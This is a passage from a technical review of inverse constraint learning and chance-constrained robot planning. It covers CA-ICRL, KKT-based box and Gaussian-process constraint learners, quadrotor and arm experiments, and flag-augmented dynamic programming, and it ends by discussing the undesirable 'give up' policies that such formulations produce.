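Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots with random disturbances and on two highway-driving tasks built from recordings of human drivers. They ran every experiment 50 times and compared the method with four others. At λ = 70 per cent, the share of trajectories that violated the true constraint fell below 30 per cent for every robot except the one in a pendulum task, where every method performed poorly. CA-ICRL also generally earned more reward than the other methods.

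With one of the walking robots and λ = 80 per cent, the violation rate eventually fell below 20 per cent with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Another experiment used the same robot with 150 demonstrations and set λ to 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. Higher values led to fewer violations and lower rewards, as intended.

They take a violation rate below 1 − λ as evidence that the constraint is strict enough with probability λ, but the rate does not establish that probability. Suppose that in each of the 50 runs the agent learned a constraint that was slightly too loose and violated the true one in 25 per cent of its trajectories. The agent would pass the test at λ = 70 per cent even though none of the 50 inferred constraints was strict enough. A direct test would count the runs in which the inferred constraint forbade everything the true one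 forbids.

There is also reason to doubt that λ is a posterior probability. The training objective depends on the network only through φ*, so a sufficiently flexible network could arrive at the same φ* for λ = 30 per cent and λ = 90 per cent by shifting the Beta distributions. Since a higher λ did reduce violations in the experiment, the effect must come from the network's structure or the course of its training. One such influence, mentioned by Subramanian and colleagues, is that a high λ makes the agent cautious from the beginning.

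Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from how often trajectories are feasible. On 500 trajectories, half of them feasible, CA-ICRL had a lower calibration error than an earlier Bayesian method for four robots and a similar error for the pendulum. This supports the probabilities for individual trajectories, but it does not test whether the whole constraint is strict enough.

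### From single trajectories to the whole constraint

The 1 − λ quantile is computed for each trajectory separately, but the claim about strictness covers all trajectories at once. In the example of the 100 corridors, each corridor is permitted with probability 99 per cent. For a hard constraint, where φ(τ) is either 0 or 1, the quantile at λ = 90 per cent is therefore 1 for every trajectory that uses a single corridor. The inferred constraint permits all 100 of these trajectories, but the true constraint certainly forbids one, so the probability that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one is zero.

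The quantiles still provide a useful bound if the probabilities behind them are correct. When every trajectory that a policy can produce is forbidden with posterior probability at most 1 − λ, the averaged violation probability is also at most 1 − λ. But this bounds the average and is not a two-level guarantee. A robot that picks a corridor at random in each episode violates the rule with probability 1 per cent per episode under every hypothesis, so the probability that it has broken the rule at least once after 100 episodes is 63 per cent. A hard constraint that was strict enough with probability 90 per cent would keep the probability of ever breaking the rule at or below 10 per cent for any number of episodes, if the robot always obeyed the constraint.

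The difference disappears when the only unknown is a single threshold. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of the smallest safe gap between two cars. If the true minimum is below 20 metres with probability 90 per cent, a rule that requires 20 metres is strict enough for every trajectory at once with the same probability. All seven of their test environments have a true constraint of this form, such as a position the robot must not pass or a maximum speed, so the experiments are weak evidence about constraints with more complicated shapes. Subramanian and colleagues also list a limitation of the method, which is that it cannot guarantee a policy will respect the true constraint.

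A planner can obtain the stronger claim in general by choosing a set of whole hypotheses with total weight λ and forbidding everything that any of them forbids. This is the credible-set method with ε = 0, and it can be restrictive. At λ = 90 per cent it closes 90 of the 100 corridors, even to a robot that needs only one. A planner that needs to run a particular policy, not publish a reusable rule, can avoid this restriction by testing that policy against whole hypotheses drawn from the posterior.

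## Planning a fixed trajectory when the dynamics are known

If the dynamics are deterministic and known, a planner can compute exactly which states a plan will visit. The only remaining uncertainty is about the constraint, so the chance constraint becomes P(τ) ≤ δ, where P(τ) is the total posterior weight of the hypotheses that the trajectory τ violates. Checking one trajectory against a short list of hypotheses is easy, but finding the optimal trajectory that satisfies the chance constraint is harder, particularly when the unknowns are continuous, such as the positions of an obstacle's edges, because there are then infinitely many hypotheses.

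Two methods address this problem for constraints learned from demonstrations, and both learn the constraints through the same optimality conditions. Chou and colleagues (2020) described the forbidden set by boxes and searched jointly for a trajectory and a collection of hypotheses that it satisfies. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) replaced the boxes with a Gaussian process.

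### What a detour reveals about a constraint

Suppose an expert walks from the point (0, 0) to the point (2, 0), measured in metres, by way of one intermediate point (x, y). The expert wants to keep the sum of the squared lengths of the two legs small:

c(x, y) = x² + y² + (2 − x)² + y².

Without a constraint, the best intermediate point is (1, 0), halfway along the straight line. The expert instead goes through (1, 1.5), where the derivative of the cost is 0 in the x direction and 6 in the y direction. Moving the point slightly down would therefore have lowered the cost. If the expert is competent, something must have prevented that move. The obvious explanation is a forbidden area directly below the point, with its upper edge at y = 1.5.

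The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions make this reasoning precise. Write the unknown constraint as g ≤ 0, where g = h − y near the expert's point and h is the height of the upper edge. If the trajectory is a local optimum, meaning that no small permitted change would lower its cost, then under mild technical assumptions there is a number λ, called a multiplier, such that

1. g ≤ 0, so the trajectory obeys the constraint;
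2. λ ≥ 0, so the constraint can only push the trajectory out of the forbidden area;
3. λg = 0, so the constraint pushes only where the trajectory touches its boundary;
4. ∇c + λ∇g = 0, so this push exactly balances the pull towards lower cost.

In the example, the fourth condition is (0, 6) + λ(0, −1) = 0, which gives λ = 6. Since λ is not zero, the third condition requires g = 0, so h = 1.5.

A real robot also has constraints that the learner knows, such as its equations of motion and the limits of its motors. Each gets its own multiplier. If a car's limited steering can account for a wide turn, the conditions can hold without an unknown obstacle.

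The conditions only compare the trajectory with its close neighbours, so an expert who walks around the long side of an obstacle satisfies them just as well as one who takes the short side. One therefore cannot use them to infer anything from the expert ignoring a much shorter route elsewhere, whereas the maximum-entropy likelihood does use this kind of evidence.

*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, an earlier paper by Chou, Ozay and Berenson, puts the KKT conditions into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem where some variables must be whole numbers. Solving the program gives a constraint that would make the demonstrations locally optimal. The 2020 method was designed for cases where no route satisfies every such constraint.

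### A posterior from the consistent constraints

In the 2020 method, each hypothesis is a list of numbers θ that specifies where the sides of one or more boxes are. A rectangle on the floor needs four numbers and a box in three dimensions needs six. The forbidden set is the union of these boxes. Enough boxes can approximate any shape, though a complicated shape may need many.

Let F be the set of θ for which suitable multipliers exist for every demonstration. Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration is equally likely under every θ that makes it locally optimal, and impossible under any other. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is then the prior restricted to F and rescaled to sum to 1.

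Suppose that before the expert's trip, the agent believed the forbidden area was a rectangle with its left edge between x = 0 and x = 1, its right edge between x = 1 and x = 2, its lower edge between y = 0 and y = 1, and its upper edge between y = 1 and y = 2. The prior is uniform over these ranges, and the four edges are independent. From the trip, the agent infers that the upper edge is at y = 1.5. It learns nothing about the other three edges, because the same trip would be locally optimal for any of their possible values.

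Under the likelihood used here, two consistent hypotheses keep their relative weights from the prior, whereas the maximum-entropy likelihood favours the one that forbids more. The prior is therefore very influential. When Chou and colleagues replaced their uniform prior with one that gave more weight to large obstacles, the planner chose more cautious trajectories given the same single demonstration.

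To find F, the method uses the fact that a single inequality can cover infinitely many hypotheses. Take a box of parameter values with centre θ and half-widths s_1, …, s_d. A linear condition a·θ ≤ b holds everywhere in that box exactly when

a·θ + Σ_i |a_i| s_i ≤ b.

With this substitution, a solver can look for the largest box of parameters in which every θ satisfies the KKT conditions. The algorithm excludes that box, looks for the next largest, and continues until none remains. Chou and colleagues prove that for box-shaped obstacles F is itself a union of boxes and that the algorithm finds all of it in finitely many steps. For other shapes they cover F with zonotopes, which are like boxes but can have slanted sides.

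### Choosing a trajectory and the hypotheses it satisfies

The planner must find the trajectory that minimizes its objective while being safe with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. (Chou and colleagues write ε for the permitted risk δ.) For each candidate trajectory, that probability is the integral of the posterior over the values of θ for which the trajectory is safe. These values can form an awkward, high-dimensional shape that changes with the trajectory.

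The method avoids the integral by choosing a trajectory and a few boxes of parameters, B_1, …, B_N, at the same time. It minimises the cost of the trajectory under three requirements:

- the trajectory is safe for every θ in every box;
- the boxes lie inside F and do not overlap;
- their total volume is at least (1 − δ) times the volume of F.

Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability of a box is its share of the volume of F. The third requirement therefore means that the trajectory is safe under hypotheses with a total posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. Because each box contains complete hypotheses and the trajectory must be safe for all of them from start to finish, this bound applies to the whole trajectory without a union bound.

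Suppose a new errand takes the agent through the point (0.3, 0.4). The rectangle covers this point only if its left edge is at or below 0.3 and its lower edge is at or below 0.4. This has probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the errand is safe with probability 0.88. But the hypotheses under which it is safe form an L-shaped region, which a single box cannot fill.

| Boxes available | Hypotheses covered | Probability counted as safe |
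|---|---|---|
| One | Left edge above 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Two | The same, plus left edge up to 0.3 with lower edge above 0.4 | 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88 |

If δ is 0.2, a planner with one box rejects this errand even though it meets the limit, while a planner with two boxes accepts it. The boxes can leave out hypotheses under which the trajectory is safe, but they never include one under which it is unsafe, so the counted probability of safety is never too high. A solution is therefore guaranteed to satisfy the chance constraint, but it may not be the lowest-cost trajectory that does.

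The guarantee depends on solving the problem as stated, but the volume requirement is difficult for solvers. A linear approximation is faster, but the planner must then check the true probability separately and tighten the limit if that probability is too low. Another shortcut adds the boxes one at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed. This can produce a smaller total than the best possible, though Chou and colleagues found that it worked well in practice.

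They also consider two variants that need no δ. One looks for the safest trajectory available, whatever its risk, and the other minimises cost divided by the probability of safety. The experiments use these variants or sampled versions of them, so they do not test how the planner performs at a risk limit fixed in advance.

### Sampled versions

The box planner needs dynamics and constraints that a mixed-integer solver can handle. For more complicated problems, Chou and colleagues draw a finite number of hypotheses from the posterior and give them to one of two existing planners.

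Minimum Constraint Removal builds a network of possible paths and searches for the one that violates the constraints under the fewest sampled hypotheses. In one test with a curved obstacle, a single demonstration and 100 sampled hypotheses, the best path violated the constraints under one of the 100. The true risk could be well above 1 per cent, because the planner chose the path using those same samples.

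The Blindfolded Traveler's Problem assigns each link in a network of paths a probability of being blocked, which the planner estimates from the samples. The planner adds a penalty of −β log p to the cost of a link that is open with probability p, then searches for the route with the lowest total cost. Summing these logarithms along a route is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the method treats the links as independent and has the same faults as the product score discussed earlier.

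Neither version guarantees that the returned path satisfies the chance constraint. The box planner's answer is trustworthy because its errors are always on the cautious side. Sampling is more flexible but loses this property.

### A quadrotor, a maze and a storage rack

In the experiments, each plan is a fixed trajectory, but the robot can switch to another when it senses something new. It removes the hypotheses that the new information rules out and plans again. If only a few surprises are possible, it can prepare the alternative trajectories before setting off.

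In one simulated task, a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) had to carry a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown size. Six parameters described the obstacle, and a seventh, the limit on control effort, represented the effect of the load. After a single demonstration, the obstacle's extent in one direction was still uncertain, and the limit on squared control effort lay somewhere between 97.85 and 100. The quadrotor had 30 time steps to reach its goal from a new, lower starting point, and no trajectory could do this safely under every remaining hypothesis. The planner's first trajectory climbed over every possible obstacle but risked exceeding the control limit. It was safe for 69.1 per cent of the posterior, which was the most the planner found in the time allowed but well below the 95 or 99 per cent that one might want from a safety guarantee.

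Chou and colleagues compared this planner with two others on true constraints drawn at random from the posterior. An optimistic planner avoided only what was certainly forbidden. A scenario baseline kept drawing hypotheses and planning to satisfy all of them until no plan could, then used the last feasible plan.

| Planner | Average number of violations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes of parameters | 0.54 | 0.94 |
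| Scenario baseline | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| Optimistic | 9.10 | 4.65 |

The box planner did better than the scenario baseline because it could choose which hypotheses to leave unsatisfied, whereas the baseline had to satisfy whichever ones it drew first. Its stated probabilities were also accurate. The four backup plans were safe for 54.9, 56.3, 73.9 and 98.0 per cent of the posterior at the time each came into use. Together with the first plan's 69.1 per cent, these figures imply an average of about 0.52 violations, close to the measured 0.54. This confirms that the planner integrates the posterior correctly, but it is not evidence that the posterior is right, since the true constraints came from that same posterior.

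In another task, a quadrotor crossed a maze using a laser scanner with a two-metre range. Five demonstrations had shown that there were five obstacles but revealed little about their size, which left 30 parameters to consider. The planner prevented all collisions by requiring the quadrotor to scan any doubtful area early enough to brake, so the posterior was used to predict which passages were likely to be open.

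The planner that used the posterior had an average total squared control effort of 1.28. A planner that obeyed every consistent hypothesis needed about five times as much, 6.29, because it took a long detour, and it had no fewer collisions. A planner that assumed unknown space was free averaged 5.51 because it kept exploring a probable dead end.

In the third task, none of the hypotheses matched the true constraint. A seven-joint arm had to move from below a shelf to above it. The model contained only one box, for the shelf, with six parameters that two demonstrations had partly determined. The arm swung wide of the shelf and hit a different box standing on the rack below, in space that every hypothesis had treated as free.

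The contact sensor detected only that some point on the end of the arm had touched something, so the method recorded 300 candidate points, at least one of which had to be forbidden. No single box was consistent with the demonstrations, the collision and the space the arm had already passed through, so the algorithm found F to be empty. The method then added a second box to the model, bringing the number of parameters to 12. It computed a new posterior and planned a route to the goal that kept further from the rack.

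The joints moved through 8.19 radians in total, compared with 18.24 for a planner that had neither the demonstrations nor the box model and 143.31 for an optimistic planner that tried one blocked path after another. The recovery succeeded, but only a collision showed that the model was too small, and nothing in the posterior had indicated this beforehand.

For the loaded quadrotor, finding F took 3.3 seconds and planning took 1.1 seconds. The same steps took about one second and about one minute for the maze, and 20 minutes and between 5 and 20 minutes for the arm. The type of measurement affects computing time more than the quantity of data does. The method could process a laser scan of 30,000 points in 1.4 seconds, because the scan shows whether each point is free. A single contact with 300 candidate points took half an hour, because the solver had to search over which of them might have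 touched.

### Learning a boundary without a fixed shape

Approximating a tree closely with boxes takes many boxes, and the difficulty of fitting them grows exponentially with their number. The 2021 method therefore uses the KKT conditions to look for points where a demonstration touches the constraint boundary, and for the direction the boundary faces at those points, without assuming a shape for the constraint.

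To find the contact points, the method checks at each time step of each demonstration whether the trajectory could be locally optimal with the unknown constraint's multiplier set to zero. If it could not, the constraint must be active there and g must equal 0. In the walking example, only the unknown constraint can cancel the derivative of 6, so (1, 1.5) is a contact point. The test can miss contacts when the expert has no reason to cross the boundary. For example, a straight path along a flat wall touches the boundary but looks optimal without the wall.

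The next step is to set the multiplier at each contact point to 1 and solve for the gradient of g. In the walking example, this gives (0, −6), while the gradient of g = h − y is (0, −1), so the direction is right but the magnitude is six times too large. Chou and colleagues prove that the solutions always include a positive multiple of the true gradient. They keep only points where the direction is unique.

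The wrong scale may change the probabilities, although they argue that it is tolerable because it does not change the shape of the boundary. In the walking example, the recovered slope measures how much extra effort the detour took, so an edge at y = 3 would have given a slope of 12. The Gaussian process uses these slopes as data. After a detour that took more effort, it can predict that g falls more quickly with distance from the edge, and so that nearby states are more likely to be safe, although the expert's effort has no bearing on their safety.

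The constraint function g is positive at forbidden states. A Gaussian process gives its values at any finite set of states a joint normal distribution. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the training data can include gradients of g as well as states where g is zero. Training also penalises functions that would forbid states the experts visited. Each hypothesis in the resulting posterior is a complete constraint function.

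### A tree that checks the whole path

The planner, GP-CCRRT, is a modified version of the rapidly exploring random tree, a standard path-finding algorithm. The root of the tree is the robot's current state. At each iteration, the algorithm picks a random target, finds the nearest node in the tree and simulates a short movement from that node towards the target. The end of that movement becomes a new node if it passes the safety check. The search stops once a node is close enough to the goal.

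For each candidate node, the planner lists all K states on the path from the root to that node and computes

P(τ is safe) = P( g(s_1) ≤ 0, …, g(s_K) ≤ 0 ).

Since the K values have a joint normal distribution, standard software can calculate this probability. The planner accepts the node only if the result is at least 1 − δ. Adding a state can never make a path safer, so the planner can discard a rejected path without losing any acceptable continuation.

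If a path has two states, and g has a mean of −1.645 and a standard deviation of 1 at each, then each state on its own is permitted with probability 95 per cent. The probability that both are permitted depends on the correlation between the two values of g.

| Correlation between the two values of g | Probability that both states are permitted | Accepted if δ = 8%? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.3% | No |
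| 0.5 | 91.2% | No |
| 0.9 | 93.2% | Yes |
| 1 | 95.0% | Yes |

The union bound gives 90 per cent in every row, so a planner that relied on it would reject the path each time. In the Gaussian process used here, correlation is high between nearby states and low between distant ones. Checking two states a centimetre apart therefore gives an estimated risk only slightly higher than checking one, and dividing a path more finely does not make its estimated risk grow without limit.

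### Accuracy and caution

Chou and colleagues tested the method on five simulated constraints: the wall of a hollow cup, high ground that a car had to avoid, a pair of boxes in a quadrotor's way, a tree in a quadrotor's way, and an obstacle near an arm with three joints. The number of demonstrations ranged from 4 for the cup to 50 for the arm. They compared the learned maps with maps from the earlier box method and from a neural network trained on the same contact points and gradients.

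Each cell below gives the percentage of states that a map falsely marked as safe, followed by the percentage it falsely marked as unsafe. The buffered map marks a state as safe only if the mean of g is at least 2.33 standard deviations below zero, which corresponds to a 99 per cent probability that the individual state is safe.

| Constraint | Gaussian process, mean only | Gaussian process, buffered | Boxes | Neural network |
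|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 4.7 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0 |
| Car | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.04 / 66.3 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Two boxes | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.14 / 87.2 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Tree | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0 / 37.8 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
| Arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.003 / 73.5 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The map based on the mean is accurate for all five constraints. The box method performs best only when the obstacle consists of two boxes and the learner knows this in advance. On the car, the tree and the arm, it did not finish within the time limits of one, two and six hours, respectively. The neural network labels almost everything as safe because it had only about a hundred contact points to learn from and could not fit the gradients.

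For the car, buffering cuts the falsely safe states from 1.7 to 0.04 per cent, but it wrongly marks 66 per cent of the states as unsafe. This problem is much smaller for the cup, because its four demonstrations followed the wall closely both inside and out. Elsewhere, large areas lie far from any contact point, so the Gaussian process has little data there. With a prior mean of zero, for example, a state far from all the data is forbidden with a probability of about one half.

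The planner does not use the buffered map directly, but it is similarly cautious. Chou and colleagues required paths to be safe with probability 90 per cent. Every state on such a path must be permitted with at least that probability, so the mean of g there must be at least 1.28 standard deviations below zero. For the car, a buffer of one standard deviation wrongly rules out 59 per cent of the states and a buffer of two rules out 65 per cent, so the planner's figure must lie between these. Chou and colleagues accept that this may restrict the robot needlessly, but add that it keeps the robot away from constraints that the demonstrations never touched.

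The planner took three minutes on average for the car, 90 seconds for the quadrotor near the tree and two minutes for the arm. The Gaussian process and the normal probabilities took up most of that time. The paper shows five plans for the car and six for the quadrotor near the tree, all of which obeyed the true constraint. These results are encouraging, but they give little evidence about whether the 90 per cent figure is accurate, because all the plans for one robot were subject to the same true constraint. The eleven plans are therefore closer to two tests than to eleven. A proper test would need many different constraints, each with its own demonstrations.

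### Exactness, scaling and assumptions

The box planner computes a lower bound on the probability of safety, which reaches the true value only if its boxes fill the set of hypotheses that the trajectory satisfies. GP-CCRRT computes the probability itself, apart from small numerical errors, for the states on its list. It could therefore accept a path that the box planner would miss because it has too few boxes. But GP-CCRRT returns the first acceptable path that reaches the goal, whereas the box planner minimises an objective function. Both check a trajectory only at discrete time steps, so a fast robot could in principle pass through a thin obstacle between two checks.

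The box method slows down as the constraint's shape becomes more complicated, because each extra box adds integer variables. The Gaussian process can easily represent complicated shapes, but it needs contact points all over the boundary, and its computation grows quickly with their number. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe it as scaling poorly with dataset size. High-dimensional constraints are also hard for this method because covering their boundaries takes far more points.

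Different assumptions about the constraint itself lead to opposite mistakes in places that no demonstration has reached. A model with one box assumes that the rest of the room is empty, so the arm moved freely into a space that contained a second obstacle. A Gaussian process gives uncertain predictions far from its data. A planner using one would probably have kept the arm away from the lower shelf, but it might also have found no route at all. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the robot can survive a collision and learn from it.

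Both methods assume that the demonstrator's trajectories are local optima of a cost function that the learner knows, although the box method can be extended to estimate unknown weights in the cost. This is a strong assumption when the demonstrators are people. The box method can relax it by replacing the KKT conditions with penalties for violating them, and a version of the arm experiment with imperfect human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, gave results similar to the original. The 2021 method does not allow for suboptimal demonstrations, which Chou and colleagues list among its limitations.

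Zhang and colleagues used KKT conditions to estimate a single unknown boundary for several simulated robots, each from one demonstration. For two robots whose true boundary was at −3, the estimates were −2.98 and −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to a demonstration that satisfied the optimality conditions less well. Computing a posterior as if such a demonstration were exactly optimal could put all the probability on the wrong value.

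Finally, both methods require a differentiable model of the robot's deterministic dynamics. *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) criticizes this requirement because such models are not always available in practice. This limitation applies to soft objects and crowded roads, among other cases.

### What has followed

Later work has extended the learning more than the planning. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses the Gaussian-process posterior to choose which demonstrations to request. For a simulated quadrotor, the resulting map classified 99.2 per cent of states correctly, compared with 94.2 per cent when demonstrations were requested at random. Better-chosen demonstrations address the main weakness of the 2021 method, its caution away from contact points. The comparison did not measure the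 safety of plans made with the map.

Other successors, including the method of Zhang and colleagues described earlier, do not require a known model. In *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) track a few points on the objects in a video, learn how these points move, and use KKT conditions to infer minimum distances and required orientations. In one example, a robot learns from a video of a person turning a hammer and inserting it into place.

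These methods pass a single estimated constraint to the planner. Qiu and colleagues protect against errors with a safety margin based on how far the learned model's predictions may have drifted, rather than a chance constraint over a posterior. The margin can cover a small error in a boundary's position, but it does not help the planner choose between two quite different explanations of the same detour.

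*Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) relaxes the assumption that no random disturbances affect the demonstrator's movements. The demonstrator sees the state only through noisy sensors and corrects its movement using a feedback rule that satisfies the constraint for every disturbance within known limits. The method applies the KKT conditions to that rule instead of to a single path. It gives a cautious estimate of which feedback rules are safe in the worst case, but does not assign them probabilities.

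## Policies under random dynamics

A planner can fix the whole trajectory in advance if the dynamics are deterministic, but under random dynamics it needs a policy that gives an action for every state the agent might reach. Planners usually compute the policy by dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state at the last step, records the expected reward from there, and works backwards one step at a time. This works because the best action depends only on the current state and the time left. With a limit on the per-trajectory violation probability, the best action can also depend on how the agent reached the current state.

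### The best action depends on the past

Suppose a robot that knows the flower bed is forbidden delivers parcels through a garden. On the way in, a gust of wind blows it into the bed with probability 0.1. Either way, it continues from the same gate, where it can take a path around the bed for a reward of 6 or a narrow plank across the bed for a reward of 10. If it takes the plank, it falls off with probability 0.2.

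Once the wind has blown the robot into the bed, the robot no longer has a reason to take the path, because a trajectory with two violations counts the same as a trajectory with one. The best choice at the gate therefore depends on the robot's history as well as its position.

Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, explain this by the form of the constraint. Total reward is a sum over steps, so a planner can split it into immediate and later reward. The probability of at least one violation is not a sum of per-step probabilities, because the steps are correlated. They show that the backward calculation can still handle a penalty that is linear in the safety probability, and add that this may be the only kind it can handle. A hard limit is not linear, since it imposes no penalty up to δ and rules out everything beyond. Their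 own solution, which adds an entire function to the state, is exact but much harder to compute than ordinary dynamic programming.

### A flag and a price

A single binary variable is enough. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* adds one to the state to record whether the trajectory has been safe so far. Call it a flag f, which starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 when the agent enters the forbidden set C:

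f_t = max( f_{t−1}, 1[(s_t, a_t) in C] ).

The violation probability is then E[f_T], the expected value of the flag at the end of the episode. The paper replaces the limit on this probability with a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(τ) ] − λ E[ f_T ].

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with two copies of each state and a single penalty of λ for the first violation, so dynamic programming can solve it. Raising λ never increases the violation probability of the resulting policy, so the planner can find the right λ by bisection. It tries the middle of an interval, checks whether the resulting policy is safe enough, and keeps the half that contains the right value. Each round also halves the bound on how far the final policy can be from optimal.

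In the garden, a robot with f = 0 has an expected value of 6 on the path and 10 − 0.2λ on the plank, so it prefers the plank if λ is below 20 and the path if λ is above 20. A robot with f = 1 takes the plank for any λ.

| Policy | Violation probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the path | 0.10 | 6.0 |
| Path if f = 0, plank if f = 1 (λ above 20) | 0.10 | 6.4 |
| Always the plank (λ below 20) | 0.28 | 10.0 |

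If δ is 0.19, the cautious policy leaves some of the permitted risk unused and the other policy exceeds the limit. The robot can toss a fair coin before each episode to choose between the last two policies in the table, which gives a violation probability of exactly 0.19 and an expected reward of 8.2. The paper proves that a mixture of two deterministic policies is always enough. If a robot without a flag tossed the coin at the gate instead, it would have the same violation probability but an expected reward of only 8.0.

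*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) replaces the bisection with two linear programs, which give an exact answer when the states and actions are finite. For tasks in which the agent must reach a target without first entering a forbidden area, it also uses a flag whose value is "still trying", "succeeded" or "failed".

The flag makes the most difference when the permitted risk is large. In a simulation of a wheeled vehicle that had to stay safe with probability 0.9, the policy with the flag had an average cost of 7,260, compared with 7,580 for a policy based on Boole's inequality. When the lowest-cost states were unsafe and the required probability was 0.6, the average costs were 4,122 with the flag and 5,822 with Boole's inequality. The extra state variable adds little computation because, once the flag is 1, the best policy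 minimises cost whatever the value of λ, so the planner needs to compute that part only once.

### One flag for each hypothesis

These papers all assume a known forbidden set. They do not cover a posterior over forbidden sets, but that extension follows from their results in a few steps.

Give the agent K flags, one for each hypothesis, where f_i switches to 1 when the trajectory enters C_i. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but it can observe its own trajectory and so can compute every flag. If f_i = 1, the agent has already broken the constraint in the event that C_i is true. The expected final value of f_i is V_i(π), so the averaged violation probability is

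Σ_i w_i V_i(π) = E[ Σ_i w_i f_{i,T} ],

which is the expected total weight of the flagged hypotheses. The planner maximises E[r(τ)] minus λ times this quantity. In effect, the agent pays λw_i the first time it enters C_i and nothing for entering it again. There is still only one limit, so the bisection and the mixture of two policies work as before.

The derivation assumes that the agent learns nothing about the constraint during the episode, so the weights stay fixed. If the owner might object to the robot's actions, the planner also has to model these objections and include the updated weights in the state.

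The main difficulty is the number of flag patterns. The planner needs a copy of every state for each pattern, and K flags can have up to 2^K patterns. Ten hypotheses can therefore require up to 1,024 copies of each state, and thirty can require more than a billion. If the forbidden sets are nested, so that each contains the one before, there are only K + 1 patterns. With an unknown speed limit, for example, a car that has driven at 105 km/h has broken a limit of 100 and every lower limit, so the flags depend only on its highest speed so far. A planner with 100 candidate limits then needs 101 copies of each state.

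Suppose the garden's owner certainly forbids the flower bed and may also forbid the lawn around it. The narrow hypothesis (bed only) has weight 0.7, and the wide one (bed and lawn) has weight 0.3. The gust now leaves the robot on the path with probability 0.6, on the lawn with probability 0.3 and in the bed with probability 0.1. From the gate, it can then follow the path for a reward of 6, cross the lawn for 10, or go straight through the bed for 15. With λ = 20, the value of each option is its reward minus 20 times the total weight of the hypotheses it newly flags.

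| Hypotheses already flagged | Probability | Path | Lawn | Bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | **6** | 10 − 6 = 4 | 15 − 20 = −5 |
| Wide | 0.3 | 6 | **10** | 15 − 14 = 1 |
| Wide and narrow | 0.1 | 6 | 10 | **15** |

The best action differs across the three patterns, so a single flag for "may have broken a rule" would not be enough. The policy earns 0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 8.1 on average. Its averaged violation probability is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19, and no policy with an equal or lower violation probability earns more. A robot without flags could achieve 0.19 only by always following the path, which earns 6.

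The same flags can enforce a two-level guarantee through the credible-set method described earlier. For each hypothesis in the set, the planner limits the flag's expected value to ε, with a separate penalty weight for each limit. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) solves a closely related problem, in which a policy must reach each of several nested targets with at least the probability set for that target. The method uses one copy of the model per target and runs in polynomial time. The paper also gives an example in which the policy's memory must grow in proportion to the number of targets, which suggests that a planner with nested constraint hypotheses cannot use many fewer than K + 1 copies.

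### Policies that give up

In the last example, a robot that the wind has blown into the flower bed will later walk straight through it. This behavior is optimal for the stated problem, but few owners would want it.

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* acknowledges that its optimal policies may be "controversial" for many applications. One of its examples is a fishery whose stock almost never recovers once it falls below 13 units. The task is to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above that level with probability at least 0.75. The optimal policy is to fish aggressively early on and, if the stock collapses, to try to catch whatever is left.

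Methods based on Boole's inequality penalize every step spent in violation, but this does not solve the problem. In the fishery, such a policy avoids a collapse until near the end, then chooses actions that cause one because few steps remain to be penalized. It also catches less, 121.7 units against 130.1. A per-step penalty can even favour the less safe of two policies. Suppose one policy enters the forbidden area at the start with probability 0.1 and stays there for three steps, while another enters at the last step with probability 0.2. With a penalty of λ per step, the expected penalties are 0.3λ and 0.2λ, so the penalty favours the second policy, which is twice as likely to violate the constraint.

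An agent may also have a reason to fail deliberately from the start. If failure is only lightly penalized, a policy can improve its objective value by using its permitted failures on episodes in which it doesn't attempt the task. The paper concludes that the formulation suits tasks that restart from the same state many times and in which the constraint no longer matters after a violation.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, consider violations that are catastrophic and irreversible. In their example, an airline wants to save fuel, and the standard formulation counts the fuel a crashed plane does not burn as a saving. They argue that the planner should minimise the cost of safe trajectories only.

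They illustrate the difference with a one-step decision. An agent can do nothing, which costs 0 and always violates the constraint, or it can make an attempt, which costs 1 and is safe with probability 0.5. The required probability of safety is 0.25. Under the standard formulation, the only optimal policy is to make the attempt with probability 0.5, because this halves the average cost and gives exactly the required probability of safety. Under the new formulation, always making the attempt is also optimal, and it doubles the probability of safety to 0.5. Doing nothing half the time does not lower the cost of a safe trajectory, which is 1 under either policy.

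In this example the coin toss still ties for best under the new formulation, so Schmid and colleagues add a second optimisation that picks the safest of the tied policies.

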